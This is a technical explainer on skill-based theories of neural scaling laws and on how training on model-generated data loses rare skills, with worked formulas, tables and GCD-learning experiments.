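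These experiments show that the proposed mechanism can produce a scaling law, but they can't show that language works the same way, because the researchers chose separate tasks that had no useful partial solutions and whose frequencies followed a power law.

### Checks on language models

Michaud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Pythia models' losses on about 10 million individual tokens. If each token depended on one skill, with the same values of a and b throughout, the losses would form two clusters. Instead, losses near zero were the most common, and the rest were spread widely. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7.

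The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, which they attribute to each of these tokens depending on several skills. They call these tokens polygenic, a term from genetics. They call the minority whose losses fell at a single size monogenic, meaning that each depends on one skill.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth, and that with only one training run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

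To find the skills, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the network's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, whereas the Pythia scaling law implies β = 1.083. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they consider the results compatible. When they tried the method on the parity tasks, where the true exponent was 1.4, it gave about 1.1.

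The scaling law gives only a rough value for β. The Pythia exponent describes the whole loss, but the theory concerns only the part above the floor. The formula for the Chinchilla models, which includes a floor, has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The parameter exponent implies β = 1.34, which predicts a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. That is fairly close to 0.28, but Michaud and colleagues found the exponents from earlier studies too messy to settle whether the prediction holds.

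A more basic problem is that a power law in the loss need not come from a power law in skills. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) analysed artificial languages in which layers of rules generate the data. The frequencies of the rules determined the exponent of the learning curve when the task was to classify sequences. When the task was to predict the next token, as language models do, the frequencies affected only local details of the curve and not its overall exponent.

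### Skills that share parts

The quantization model treats skills as independent, although Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. Minniti and colleagues give the example of a network learning to compute x⁸, which is much easier once it has learned to square a number. In their extension of the model, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where p is how often the skill comes up and κ is how hard it is to learn given the skills the network has already learned. A network can therefore learn a rare skill early if it has already learned the simpler skills that make it up.

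They tested this with 32 tasks that each combined two parities, one unique to the task and one shared by all of them. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. In the task they examined closely, the network learned the unique parity first. When this parity is 0, which is half the time, it determines the answer by itself. The loss paused at the level that corresponds to knowing only this parity, then fell again when the network learned the shared one.

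In another experiment, some tasks built on the answers to simpler ones. When the complex tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones in the training data, the network learned the simpler ones first. When the complex tasks appeared five times as often, it learned most of them first, apparently without using the answers to the simpler ones. Whether skills share parts can therefore depend on the mix of training data as well as on the skills themselves.

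*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that understanding any piece of text takes several skills, drawn at random from a large set. For example, a text may require knowledge of grammar, an understanding of causes and some familiarity with city councils. A model's competence at a skill is the share of test questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill, so competence is graded, not all-or-nothing.

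Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given instead of modeling training. Under this law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss (the part above the unavoidable uncertainty of language). They also assume that mistakes on suitable test questions are proportional to this excess. A theorem about random graphs then guarantees a certain level of competence at most skills.

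The argument extends to combinations of skills by joining the texts in pairs. Each joined text involves twice as many skills, which can be treated as the original number of skill pairs, and is about twice as likely to contain a mistake. If scaling up has already halved the error rate, the joined texts are as error-prone as single texts were before, so the theorem's guarantee for single skills now applies to pairs. A further tenfold increase in scale extends the guarantee to groups of four, and another to groups of eight.

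10,000 skills can form about 10²⁷ groups of eight, far more than any training set could contain. A model that is competent with most of these groups must therefore handle groups it has never seen.

The theory guarantees less about rare skills. It assumes that the model has probably seen every individual skill in training and that only the combinations are new. The guarantee also weights skills by how often they come up, and the rarest carry so little weight that a model could fail at all of them without contradicting the theorem.

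*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction about combinations by asking chatbots to write text that used every skill in a randomly chosen set. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which by the paper's calculations suggests that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) estimates an 11% chance that such a combination was already in the training data, leaving out common skills and assuming two trillion training tokens. Two smaller models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, succeeded less than 11% of the time on skills held out of their fine-tuning.

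### Percolation

Shared parts can also produce sudden jumps. Percolation theory describes what happens when one adds links between points at random. At first the points form only small clusters, but beyond a critical number of links, one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of them. Gokhale (2023) proposed in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* that grokking and sudden jumps as networks get larger are percolation among the algorithms a network can represent. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) applies similar mathematics to skills, linking two learned skills if they occur in the same text.

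Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* by training transformers on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. If the training text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a lawyer walking, the network could infer that a lawyer can also be stoic, because a chain of known pairs connects the two. If telephones are only mentioned as ringing, no chain connects them to stoicism, and the network cannot learn that combination.

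For a class with E entities and K properties, the theory predicts a critical number of about √(E × K) different pairs. With 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

The networks did begin to generalise after a training time roughly proportional to √K. This held for both the share of valid sentences and the average probability of valid properties, a continuous measure. Validity reached 30 to 35%, although the pairs seen in training could account for 20% at most. Percolation did not explain why the networks' ability to unscramble sentences appeared after a time proportional to K^1.5, and Lubana and colleagues have no other explanation for it.

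### The order of learning in real models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order of learning in public language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chained simple ones together. For each saved copy of a model, they recorded which tasks it could do with at least 80% accuracy.

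The order was similar across models, even those trained on different data, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. This is what one would expect if all networks learn skills from roughly the same ordered list. But Liu and colleagues did not compare the order with how often each skill appeared in the training data, so their results don't show that frequency determined it.

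They also checked whether the model learned composite tasks after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, it learned the composite task no earlier than either part, but in 19 it could do the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. Learning the parts first is therefore common but not necessary, as in the parity experiments of Minniti and colleagues.

The order in which models learn skills also depends on how the parts of each skill fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers with arithmetic. The models learned calculations that split evenly into smaller ones before they learned long, lopsided chains, and they could reuse the parts in arrangements they had not seen.

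### When a rare skill needs rare examples

If skills are independent, a network can't learn a skill when too few of its examples remain in the training data. Suppose a skill comes up once in 10,000 examples and a network needs 100 examples to learn it. A training set of 2 million examples contains about 200 examples of the skill. If degraded data contains only 50, the network never learns the skill, however much other material there is. Repeating the data doesn't help in this model either. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the theory to repeated data, assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills.

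If the same skill is a combination of common ones, the network might learn it from 50 examples or from none. Whether the skill is lost then depends on whether the missing examples contained a new part or only an unusual arrangement of familiar parts. For example, a fact about an obscure village is a new part if nothing else in the data implies it, and the network cannot recover it by combining other things it has learned.

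In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), the training images included handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once. Models that had memorised these examples could correctly handle test images containing two of the characters together. A heavy penalty on large parameters prevented other models from memorising the examples, and those models did much worse. One example can therefore be enough, contrary to the assumption of a high fixed threshold, but losing it could also cause errors on every combination that includes that character.

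Knowing all the parts of a task isn't always enough to do it. Minniti and colleagues trained transformers to write numbers out in English from only 300 examples, few of which had zeros in the middle, such as 3002. One network got 85% right on a balanced test but only 62% on numbers of this kind, although their names use ordinary words. Additional guidance derived from a program for naming numbers raised accuracy on these numbers to 89%.

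In the experiments in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), models could regain basic skills left out of earlier training only by practising combinations that included them, not by practising the skills alone. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training images, image generators learned to combine skills better from many different combinations than from more examples of fewer combinations.

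In the percolation model, unlike the independent model, losing rare pairs can affect a network's ability to infer other combinations. If the data contains far more links than the critical number, a network could lose many rare pairs and still infer them from the rest. Close to the critical number, losing a few more could break up the large cluster, and the network could then no longer infer many other combinations whose parts are still common.

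## What the mathematics predicts when the rare data is missing

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues calculate how a scaling law changes when a model learns from data that has lost its rare content. Like Michaud and colleagues, they assume a long list of separate skills whose frequencies follow a power law. They calculate how many skills a model can still learn from data produced by another model. They test the predictions on networks that find greatest common divisors and on Llama 2, a language model from Meta.

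### A learner that only memorises

The theory uses a very simple learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2021. Each training example pairs an item with its one right answer, and the learner stores every pair. In a test, it gives the stored answer if it has one and no answer otherwise. It has unlimited memory and never generalises, so it fails only on items missing from its training data.

Suppose item i has a probability p(i) proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. The chance that T independent examples all miss it is (1 − p(i))^T. The expected error is therefore

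p(1) × (1 − p(1))^T + p(2) × (1 − p(2))^T + …

Items much more common than one in T are almost certainly in the data, and items much rarer than that are almost certainly not. The boundary lies near rank T^(1/β). Since the items beyond any rank n make up a share of the data roughly proportional to n^(−(β−1)),

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β),

where ≈ means "up to a constant factor". The quantization model has the same exponent for data.

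Now suppose that the training data comes from a generator that never produces anything beyond rank k, while the test still uses the clean frequencies. The learner gets every item beyond k wrong, however many examples it sees, and these items add a fixed amount to the error:

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1)).

The two terms are equal when T = k^β. After about that many samples, more generated data hardly helps, because almost every example repeats something already learned.

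### An example with a thousand surviving skills

With β = 1.5 and a cut at k = 1,000, the missing skills make up about 2.4% of the clean data. Under the formula, useful learning ends after about 1,000^1.5, or 32,000, samples. The true figure is somewhat higher because the formula omits constant factors. The thousandth skill appears about once in 83,000 clean samples.

The table compares clean data, generated data with this cut, and a mixture in which 2% of the samples are clean. It also gives the chance that the training data contains skill number 2,000, which lies beyond the cut.

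| Samples | Error, clean | Error, generated | Error, mixture | Skill 2,000 present, clean | Skill 2,000 present, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 35% | 0.9% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 99% | 8% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | nearly 100% | 58% |
| 100 million | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

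Skill 2,000 comes up once in about 234,000 clean samples, once in about 11.7 million samples of the mixture, and never in purely generated data. At 10,000 samples the three kinds of data are equally good, because a learner with so few examples would miss most of the tail even in clean data. A small experiment could therefore show no harm from generated data that would limit a learner in a larger experiment.

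Hutter's learner needs only one example of each skill. A network that needed 100, as in the earlier quantization model example, would have to see about 23 million clean samples, or 1.2 billion samples of the mixture, to learn skill 2,000, but the exponents would stay the same.

### Why average loss hides missing skills

After a million samples, the learner with clean data answers 99.1% of questions correctly and the learner with generated data answers 97.6%. The second learner lacks every skill beyond the thousandth, though it scores only 1.5 percentage points lower.

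The gap would be even harder to notice in a language model. Hutter's learner can reach zero error, so a floor of 2.4% eventually stands out, but the loss on real text never approaches zero because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.5, and lacking a skill adds 1 to the loss whenever that skill is needed. Losing the tail raises the average by 0.024, or about 1%. By the scaling law for the Pythia models, a model with 11% fewer parameters would show the same increase. Someone looking only at the average could easily mistake the missing skills for the effect of a slightly smaller model or a slightly worse training run.

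How much the damage shows in the average depends heavily on β. A cut at rank 1,000 removes 47% of the data when β = 1.1, 2.4% when β = 1.5, and 0.06% when β = 2. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), which describes scaling as a frontier moving into the tail, notes that a large share of the data remains in the rarest patterns as the exponent approaches 1. The damage would then show in the average at once, whereas with a large β a model could lose nearly all the rare skills without a measurable change.

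For this reason, *SynthSentry* (2026), a method for detecting generated text in training data, uses a tail-sensitive measure instead of an average. Testing rare skills one at a time would be more direct, but it requires a list of them.

### How a finite sample cuts the tail

Even if nobody restricts its output, a generator that learned by counting T₀ clean samples will mostly lack items with a probability below about 1/T₀. This amounts to a cut at

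k ≈ T₀^(1/β).

Putting this into the error formula gives T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. In the example, c is one third, so halving the second term would require eight times as much clean data for the generator. Drawing more samples from the existing generator would not reduce that term.

A cut at rank 1,000 corresponds to a generator that has seen about 83,000 clean samples, but which skills appear in those samples depends partly on chance. The generator still has a 30% chance of having seen skill 2,000, and it may lack some skills more common than skill 1,000. Deliberate top-k sampling, by contrast, makes a sharp cut.

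### Repeated generations

Dohmatob and colleagues apply the same argument to a chain of models in which each learns from the output of the one before. Each of n rounds adds another T₀^(−c), so

error ≈ T^(−c) + n × T₀^(−c).

If every model is trained on the same number of samples, the error after n rounds is about n + 1 times that of a model trained on clean data. Larger samples in the earlier rounds delay the damage. By the paper's criterion, collapse happens when n is much greater than (T₀/T)^c, where T₀ is the number of samples for each earlier model and T is the number for the last one. With β = 1.5, (T₀/T)^c is 10 if the earlier models each had 1,000 times as many samples as the last one.

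The linear growth seems too pessimistic for chance losses alone. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed the same kind of chain, in which each model counts frequencies and then produces a new sample of the same size. An item that occurred λ times in the original data survives n rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/n). For λ = 100, this lower bound is 99.99% after 10 rounds and 63% after 100. For an item seen once, it is only about 10% after 10 rounds.

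For frequencies that follow a power law, this implies that the error grows in proportion to n^(1−1/β) instead of n. With β = 1.5, eight rounds of generated data multiply the error by about 1.7, whereas the linear formula, taken literally, gives 9. The error grows more slowly because the first rounds remove most of the items that were at serious risk, and those that remain usually have more copies. Suresh and colleagues derived their result for single words, but their predictions also closely matched simulations with short word sequences from Wikipedia, using a million tokens per generation.

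Deliberate restrictions on the output behave differently again. If a generator keeps only its 1,000 most common items, a second round of the same cut removes nothing more. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 removes roughly a tenth of what is left each time, so the total loss grows almost linearly at first, from about 10% after one round to 19% after two and 27% after three. The damage therefore depends on how each generation loses its rare content as well as on the number of generations.

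### Mixing in clean data

A small share of clean data eventually repairs the damage in this model. Let π be the share of samples that are clean, with the rest cut at rank k. Up to about k^β/π samples, the error follows the same curve as for purely generated data, including the plateau. After that,

error ≈ (πT)^(−(β−1)/β).

This is the error the learner would have had from the πT clean samples alone. The generated samples no longer help, but they do no harm beyond the extra training they require. With 2% clean data, reaching a given error takes 50 times as many samples as it would with only clean data.

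In the example, the formula predicts that the plateau ends at about 1.6 million samples, and the table shows recovery well under way at 10 million. Someone who stopped at a million samples would see that the error had barely changed since 100,000 and might wrongly conclude that the clean 2% was useless.

Dohmatob and colleagues call this pattern grokking because progress resumes after a long plateau. Unlike the networks that grokked modular arithmetic, this learner plateaus because it lacks examples of the missing skills.

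Generated data can also help when clean data is scarce. With 1,000 clean samples and β = 1.5, Hutter's learner makes 9.4% errors. Adding a million generated samples with the cut at rank 1,000 reduces this to 2.4%. But the generator must have been trained on far more than those 1,000 samples to have learned a thousand skills. This may help explain why developers often get good results when a stronger model generates the data. The advantage disappears once the developer has more than about k^β clean samples.

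### Buying only the missing part

A developer might instead collect rare examples on purpose. Dohmatob and colleagues consider adding an equal number of clean samples, all from rank N onwards. If N is just beyond the cut at k, the learner recovers the clean scaling law. If N is larger than k by some fixed factor, the skills between k and N are still missing and the error again reaches a plateau, so Dohmatob and colleagues call buying such deep tail data worthless.

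That is true of the exponent but not of the error itself. Their derivation gives an error floor proportional to k^(−(β−1)) − N^(−(β−1)), which is the share of test questions that fall in the gap. In the example, data starting at rank 2,000 would lower the floor from 2.4% to 0.7%, and data starting at rank 10,000 would lower it to 1.7%. Either dataset would also supply many skills that the generated data lacks. In practice, it is hard to find where the cut lies because nobody has a ranked list of the skills in real text.

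### Larger models

Hutter's learner has unlimited memory, so it can't show whether a larger model would compensate for missing data. For that, the theory borrows a model of memory from Cabannes and colleagues. Each item and each answer is a random vector of d numbers, and the learner stores all the pairs by adding them into one d × d table. The pairs interfere with one another, and a larger d reduces the interference. The error now has three terms:

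error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + d^(−a) + k^(−(β−1)).

The exponent a depends on how the learner stores the pairs. If it weights them by how often they occur, which resembles the simplest training method, a = (1 − 1/β)/2. If it gives every pair it has seen the same weight, which resembles the widely used Adam method, a = β − 1.

Increasing d leaves the last term unchanged, so a larger memory can't recover skills that are not in the data. With β = 1.5 and equal weights, the second and third terms are equal when d = k, so in the example, capacity beyond about 1,000 would help little. With weights based on frequency, rare pairs have such small weights that the two terms aren't equal until d is about a billion, so increasing capacity well beyond 1,000 would continue to improve the model, even with the tail missing.

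### When rare data becomes rarer but does not vanish

Tail narrowing raises the frequency exponent from β to β′. The learner with T samples now sees items up to about rank T^(1/β′), while the test still uses the original exponent β. The error is therefore

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β′).

Lowering the temperature slows progress but never stops it. With β = 1.5, a temperature of 0.9 gives β′ = 1.67, and halving the error takes about 10 times as much data instead of 8. A temperature of 0.5 gives β′ = 3, and halving the error takes 64 times as much. Skill 2,000 comes up once in about 670,000 samples at a temperature of 0.9. At 0.5 it comes up once in 9.6 billion, so it has effectively vanished, although its probability is not zero.

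*A Tale of Tails* describes narrowing as a smaller exponent and links it to temperatures above 1. Its derivation implies the opposite, because a smaller exponent would make rare items more common and speed up learning.

Mixing in clean data helps here too, but how much depends on how strong the narrowing is. Generated data remains the main source of common skills, while clean data becomes the main source of skills beyond some rank. With 2% clean data, that rank is about 22 at a temperature of 0.5, where narrowing is strong, so the clean data is very useful. At 0.9, where narrowing is mild, the rank is in the tens of billions, so the clean data makes almost no difference.

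In real text, a cut can also turn into narrowing. Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens at each position, but a rare sentence may consist entirely of tokens likely enough to survive. In simulations with 100-token sequences, Dohmatob and colleagues found that top-p sampling affected whole sequences in a way similar to narrowing.

### Questions with several possible answers

The results so far assume that each item has one right answer. In language, the same words can have many continuations, so Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse a learner that counts how often each token follows another. When the rarest tokens are missing from every list of possible next tokens, the error still has a floor. For β between 1 and 2, the exponents are the same as before.

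However, the recovery from a mixture is no longer complete. A learner that counts will learn the mixture's frequencies, which differ from the clean frequencies no matter how much data it has. Suppose the possible next tokens have the frequencies in the example, and 2% of the data is clean. The learner eventually gives each token beyond the cut one fiftieth of its correct probability. This adds 3.9 to the loss whenever such a token comes next, but raises the average loss by only about 0.07.

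In the simulations, the sharp recovery became a shallow S-shaped curve. When the supply of clean data was fixed at 10,000 samples, adding more generated data eventually increased the error. Complete recovery therefore seems more plausible for arithmetic than for ordinary text.

### Assumptions that could change the result

Hutter's learner can't infer an unseen skill from others, so the theory leaves out the effects of parts that skills share. These effects could make the real loss smaller or larger than the theory predicts.

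In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption by giving the learner some chance of answering correctly on unseen items and some chance of failing on seen ones. The breakpoints remain at about k^β and k^β/π samples. They also observed rapid learning, a plateau and renewed learning in a long-tailed image classification task. But in their model the chance of success on an unseen item depends only on its rank, not on which related items are in the data, so the model doesn't test whether shared parts could make up for missing items.

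A bigger limitation is that the theory assumes a generator leaves out what it doesn't know, whereas real models often give a wrong answer instead. In the 2% mixture, 49 of every 50 examples of skill 2,000 might then be wrong. More data would not help a learner that adopts the most common answer, because it would only become more likely to choose the wrong one. The recovery theorem applies when the generated data contains no examples of the missing skills, but not when it contradicts the clean data.

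The theory also treats the samples as independent and the frequencies as fixed. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) adapts Hutter's approach to repeated text by counting only independent examples. A million similar generated stories may contain relatively few of these. Rare subjects can also become more frequent, since developers can prompt a generator to write about them. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) notes that the main results for infinitely many items require an exponent above 1. The exponent for words is close to 1 and often below it, so the formulas can't be applied directly to a vocabulary.

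### Wrong answers in the mixture

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study generated data that is wrong instead of missing. Their main model is linear regression, which predicts a number from d input values by giving each a weight. The clean data follows one set of weights plus random noise, and the generated data follows a slightly different set. Let s be the generated share of n samples, σ² the variance of the noise, and c² the average squared difference between the two sets of answers. When n is much larger than d,

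error ≈ σ² × d/n + s² × c².

The first term shrinks as the data grows, but the second doesn't. With plenty of data, the fitted weights approach an average that lies a fraction s of the way from the right weights to the wrong ones. The square of that displacement is s²c², so the error can't fall to zero while s is above zero, however large the clean share is.

This is compatible with the recovery theorem of *A Tale of Tails*, despite the apparent contradiction, because generated data affects the two models differently. Hutter's learner stores each skill separately, and the generated examples never contradict the clean ones. In regression, every example affects the same weights, so wrong examples keep moving them away from their correct values.

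According to the paper's abstract, one generated example in 1,000 can be enough to cause collapse, meaning that larger training sets stop improving performance. In the formula, the floor at that share is a millionth of c². If σ² and c² are both 1, the floor matches the error from noise only when there are a million samples for every input value. At a share of 10%, 100 samples per input value are enough. The result describes the limit of very large datasets, and a developer with a small amount of fairly accurate generated data might never notice the floor.

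In a simplified neural network, poor generated data did more damage to larger models. But once a model had more adjustable numbers than training samples, making it larger could reduce the damage, though not eliminate it.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested this on simple children's stories. They generated new stories with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, then trained other models on mixtures containing from 0.1% to 100% generated text. Even with moderate shares of generated text, models improved more slowly as training data was added, but the researchers only expect that improvement would eventually plateau. With generated text alone, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion. This fits the theory, but the average loss on simple stories can't show what happened to rare skills.

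They also tried replacing the answers in the generated data with the latest model's predictions, retraining, and repeating the process. When half the data was clean, this restored the clean scaling law. But it always did worse than discarding the generated half, and it required knowing which half was generated.

### Keeping a connection to clean data

Much of the theory of repeated training assumes that each generation discards the data before it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that collapse is then certain in a simple statistical model of language, but that models trained on a mix of original and generated data can stay close to the original if the amount of generated data is limited. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that increasing the sample size with each generation can also prevent collapse, but the samples must grow faster if the models'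 estimates are biased. *Context Collapse* proves that collapse occurs in linear regression and in fitting a bell curve unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data is kept.

Keeping the original data alongside the generated data avoids collapse in many standard statistical models. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the error then stays within a factor of π²/6, about 1.64, of the error from the original data. The benefit is even clearer for Hutter's learner, because nothing in the original data can disappear. Keeping the original data therefore protects existing skills, but generated data can't add a skill that the original lacked.

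Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extend the analysis to several models that learn from one another. A model can avoid collapse without seeing any natural data directly if its sources trace back to natural data or to a fixed model. If any of its sources belongs to a loop of models with no such connection, the model collapses even if its other sources are sound. Their theorems concern errors in estimated parameters, so a fixed teacher that lacks a rare skill would count as a stable source even though it could not pass that skill on.

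Some losses may also be temporary, because neural networks can still give some probability to content missing from their training data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) therefore allows for recovery when it forecasts the chance that a generator's coverage of rare content will fall below a chosen level within a limited number of rounds.

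A single round of generated data can even help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that mixing rephrased web text with natural text made the validation loss fall faster, while newly written textbook-style text often made results worse. Rephrasing starts from clean documents, so it can preserve rare subjects that a model writing from scratch would seldom choose. The theory of a fixed cut at rank k fits the textbook-style text better.

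## An arithmetic experiment on clean and generated data

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both. For example, the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob and colleagues used GCD problems to test whether networks trained on generated data miss skills they would have learned from clean data. These problems suit the test because each has one right answer and some answers are far rarer than others.

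### How a network learns the GCD

The task comes from *Learning the greatest common divisor*, in which Charton (2023) trained small transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million, together with their GCDs. The network receives each number as a sequence of digits in some base. In base 10 the digits of 160 are 1, 6 and 0, and in base 30 they are 5 and 10.

Two random numbers have a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), a power law with β = 2. The probability is 61% for a GCD of 1, 15% for 2, 0.6% for 10 and about one in 16,000 for 100. Charton measured both accuracy on random pairs and the number of GCDs up to 100 that a network got right. A base-10 network was right on 84.7% of random pairs but got only 13 of the 100 GCDs right.

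The base matters because the last digits of a number show some of its divisors. In base 10, they show whether it is divisible by 2, 4, 5 or 25, but not whether it is divisible by 3 or 7. The 13 GCDs were all products of powers of 2 and 5.

When the network hadn't learned a pair's GCD, it answered with the largest GCD it had learned that divides both numbers. The GCD of 210 and 140 is 70, but the base-10 network answered 10. According to Charton, the network sorts pairs into groups it can tell apart and gives each group's most common GCD. It can't test for divisibility by 3 or 7, so it puts pairs with GCDs of 10, 30 and 70 in the same group, where 10 is the most common.

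The networks learned new GCDs in bursts. One base-30 network could soon identify 17 of them. After about 15 million training pairs it learned 25, 50, 75 and 100. At about 66 million it learned 8, 24, 40 and 72, and at about 198 million it learned 27 and 54. A GCD of 72 is 81 times rarer than a GCD of 8, yet the network learned both in the same burst because it could already test for divisibility by 9. A network can therefore learn a rare GCD with little extra training when it learns a more common one that shares a factor.

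Some bursts were abrupt. A base-1000 network made no visible progress for 100 epochs (an epoch is 300,000 new pairs). Its accuracy on pairs with a GCD of 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs. Those five epochs included about 100,000 such pairs, compared with nearly 4 million in the earlier training. Exact-match scoring can't fully explain the jump. A GCD below 100 has only one digit in base 1000, so errors don't multiply over a long answer, and the loss also dropped suddenly.

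These jumps appeared as training time and the amount of data increased, but model size made hardly any difference. Charton's base-30 networks were right on about 93% of random pairs whether they had fewer than 300,000 parameters or 714 million.

### Making rare or easy examples more common

Charton then changed the training data but still tested on the same kinds of pairs. One change made rare GCDs more common by sampling each GCD k in proportion to 1/k instead of 1/k². Another made small numbers more common, so that the data contained as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. The second change gave the network many easy examples, such as the GCD of 6 and 9, without changing how often each GCD occurred. The table shows how many GCDs up to 100 the best of a few networks learned, though the length of training varied somewhat between columns.

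| Base | Original data | Rare GCDs more common | Small numbers more common | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 65 |
| 420 | 38 | 47 | 59 | 88 |
| 1000 | 22 | 31 | 71 | 91 |
| 2017 | 4 | 6 | 63 | 88 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 65 | 88 |
| 4913 | 17 | 9 | 57 | 88 |

Making rare GCDs more common had mixed effects by itself, and for bases 2023 and 4913 the networks learned fewer GCDs than before. Adding easy examples helped much more, and did so for every base. With the easy examples included, extra examples of rare GCDs also helped in all six of these bases, though they lowered the number learned in bases 2 and 4. A network can therefore fail to learn a skill because the data lacks easy examples that lead up to it, even if examples of the skill itself are as common as before.

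When all 100 GCDs were equally common in the training data, a base-1000 network learned 95 of them, and networks with some larger bases learned up to 99. But the base-1000 network was right on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, which make up most random pairs. In base 10, accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch. No GCD in a group was now more common than the others, so the network's answer for that group changed from one epoch to the next.

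Easy examples also helped with a related task. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained similar networks to find the remainder when a^b is divided by c. Accuracy was 13% with uniformly sampled a and b, 28% when the answers were balanced, and 80% when small values of a and b were more common. The network also learned in bursts. Its accuracy for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92, all multiples of 23, rose from about 20% to 100% within the same 25 epochs. Africa and colleagues used a single seed, so the exact timing may be due to chance.

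Rebalancing doesn't always work. In *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025), networks learned to predict long steps in the Collatz sequence, in which one halves an even number, or triples an odd number and adds 1. Numbers whose binary form ends in a long run of ones are rare and hard for the networks. Making them more common in the training data did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

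### Repeating a few examples

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found that networks can learn more GCDs from repeated examples than from the same number of new ones. This conflicts with the quantization model, in which a rare skill needs enough different examples and repeating the same ones adds nothing. They trained base-1000 networks on about a billion GCD examples in total, counting repeats. Networks that saw only new examples learned 27 GCDs on average, while those that saw 25 million examples about 42 times each learned 62. Too much repetition was harmful, and networks that repeated only a million examples learned just 21.

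Repeating a tiny set of examples was enough to help the networks learn more GCDs. Charton and Kempe picked 50,000 examples at random and drew a quarter of the training data from them, keeping the rest new. After 600 million examples, the networks had learned 67 GCDs on average, compared with 25 without the repeats. Because the repeated examples were chosen at random, rare GCDs remained as rare as before, and only about 12 of the 50,000 pairs would be expected to have a GCD of 50. Choosing the repeated examples to favour large GCDs brought little or no further gain.

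A common skill can also be hard to learn. In another of Charton and Kempe's tasks, networks had to multiply two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Nearly all the possible answers are equally common. None of the 30 networks trained on 600 million new examples learned the task, but 7 of the 25 trained on 50 million examples, each shown 12 times, reached 99% accuracy. The researchers don't know how a network benefits from seeing an example again after hundreds of thousands of others.

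These results mean that the number of GCDs a model learns from clean data depends heavily on how it is trained. In the comparison with generated data, that number is therefore a baseline for one training recipe, not the most a model can learn from clean data.

### Learning from another network's answers

Dohmatob and colleagues first trained one network for each of six bases on about 300 million correctly answered pairs. They then froze these teacher networks and used them to answer new random pairs. Next, they trained student networks of the same design from scratch, on either the teachers' answers or correct ones. Since a teacher can answer any number of pairs, generated data was as plentiful as clean data.

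Between 3% and 15% of the teachers' generated answers on random pairs were wrong, depending on the base. The table shows how many GCDs under 100 each network had learned.

| Base | Teacher | Generated, 60 million | Clean, 60 million | Generated, 1 billion | Clean, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 31 |
| 420 | 38 | 38 | 34 | 38 | 40 |
| 1000 | 22 | 22 | 13 | 22 | 33 |
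| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2023 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 4913 | 17 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 31 |

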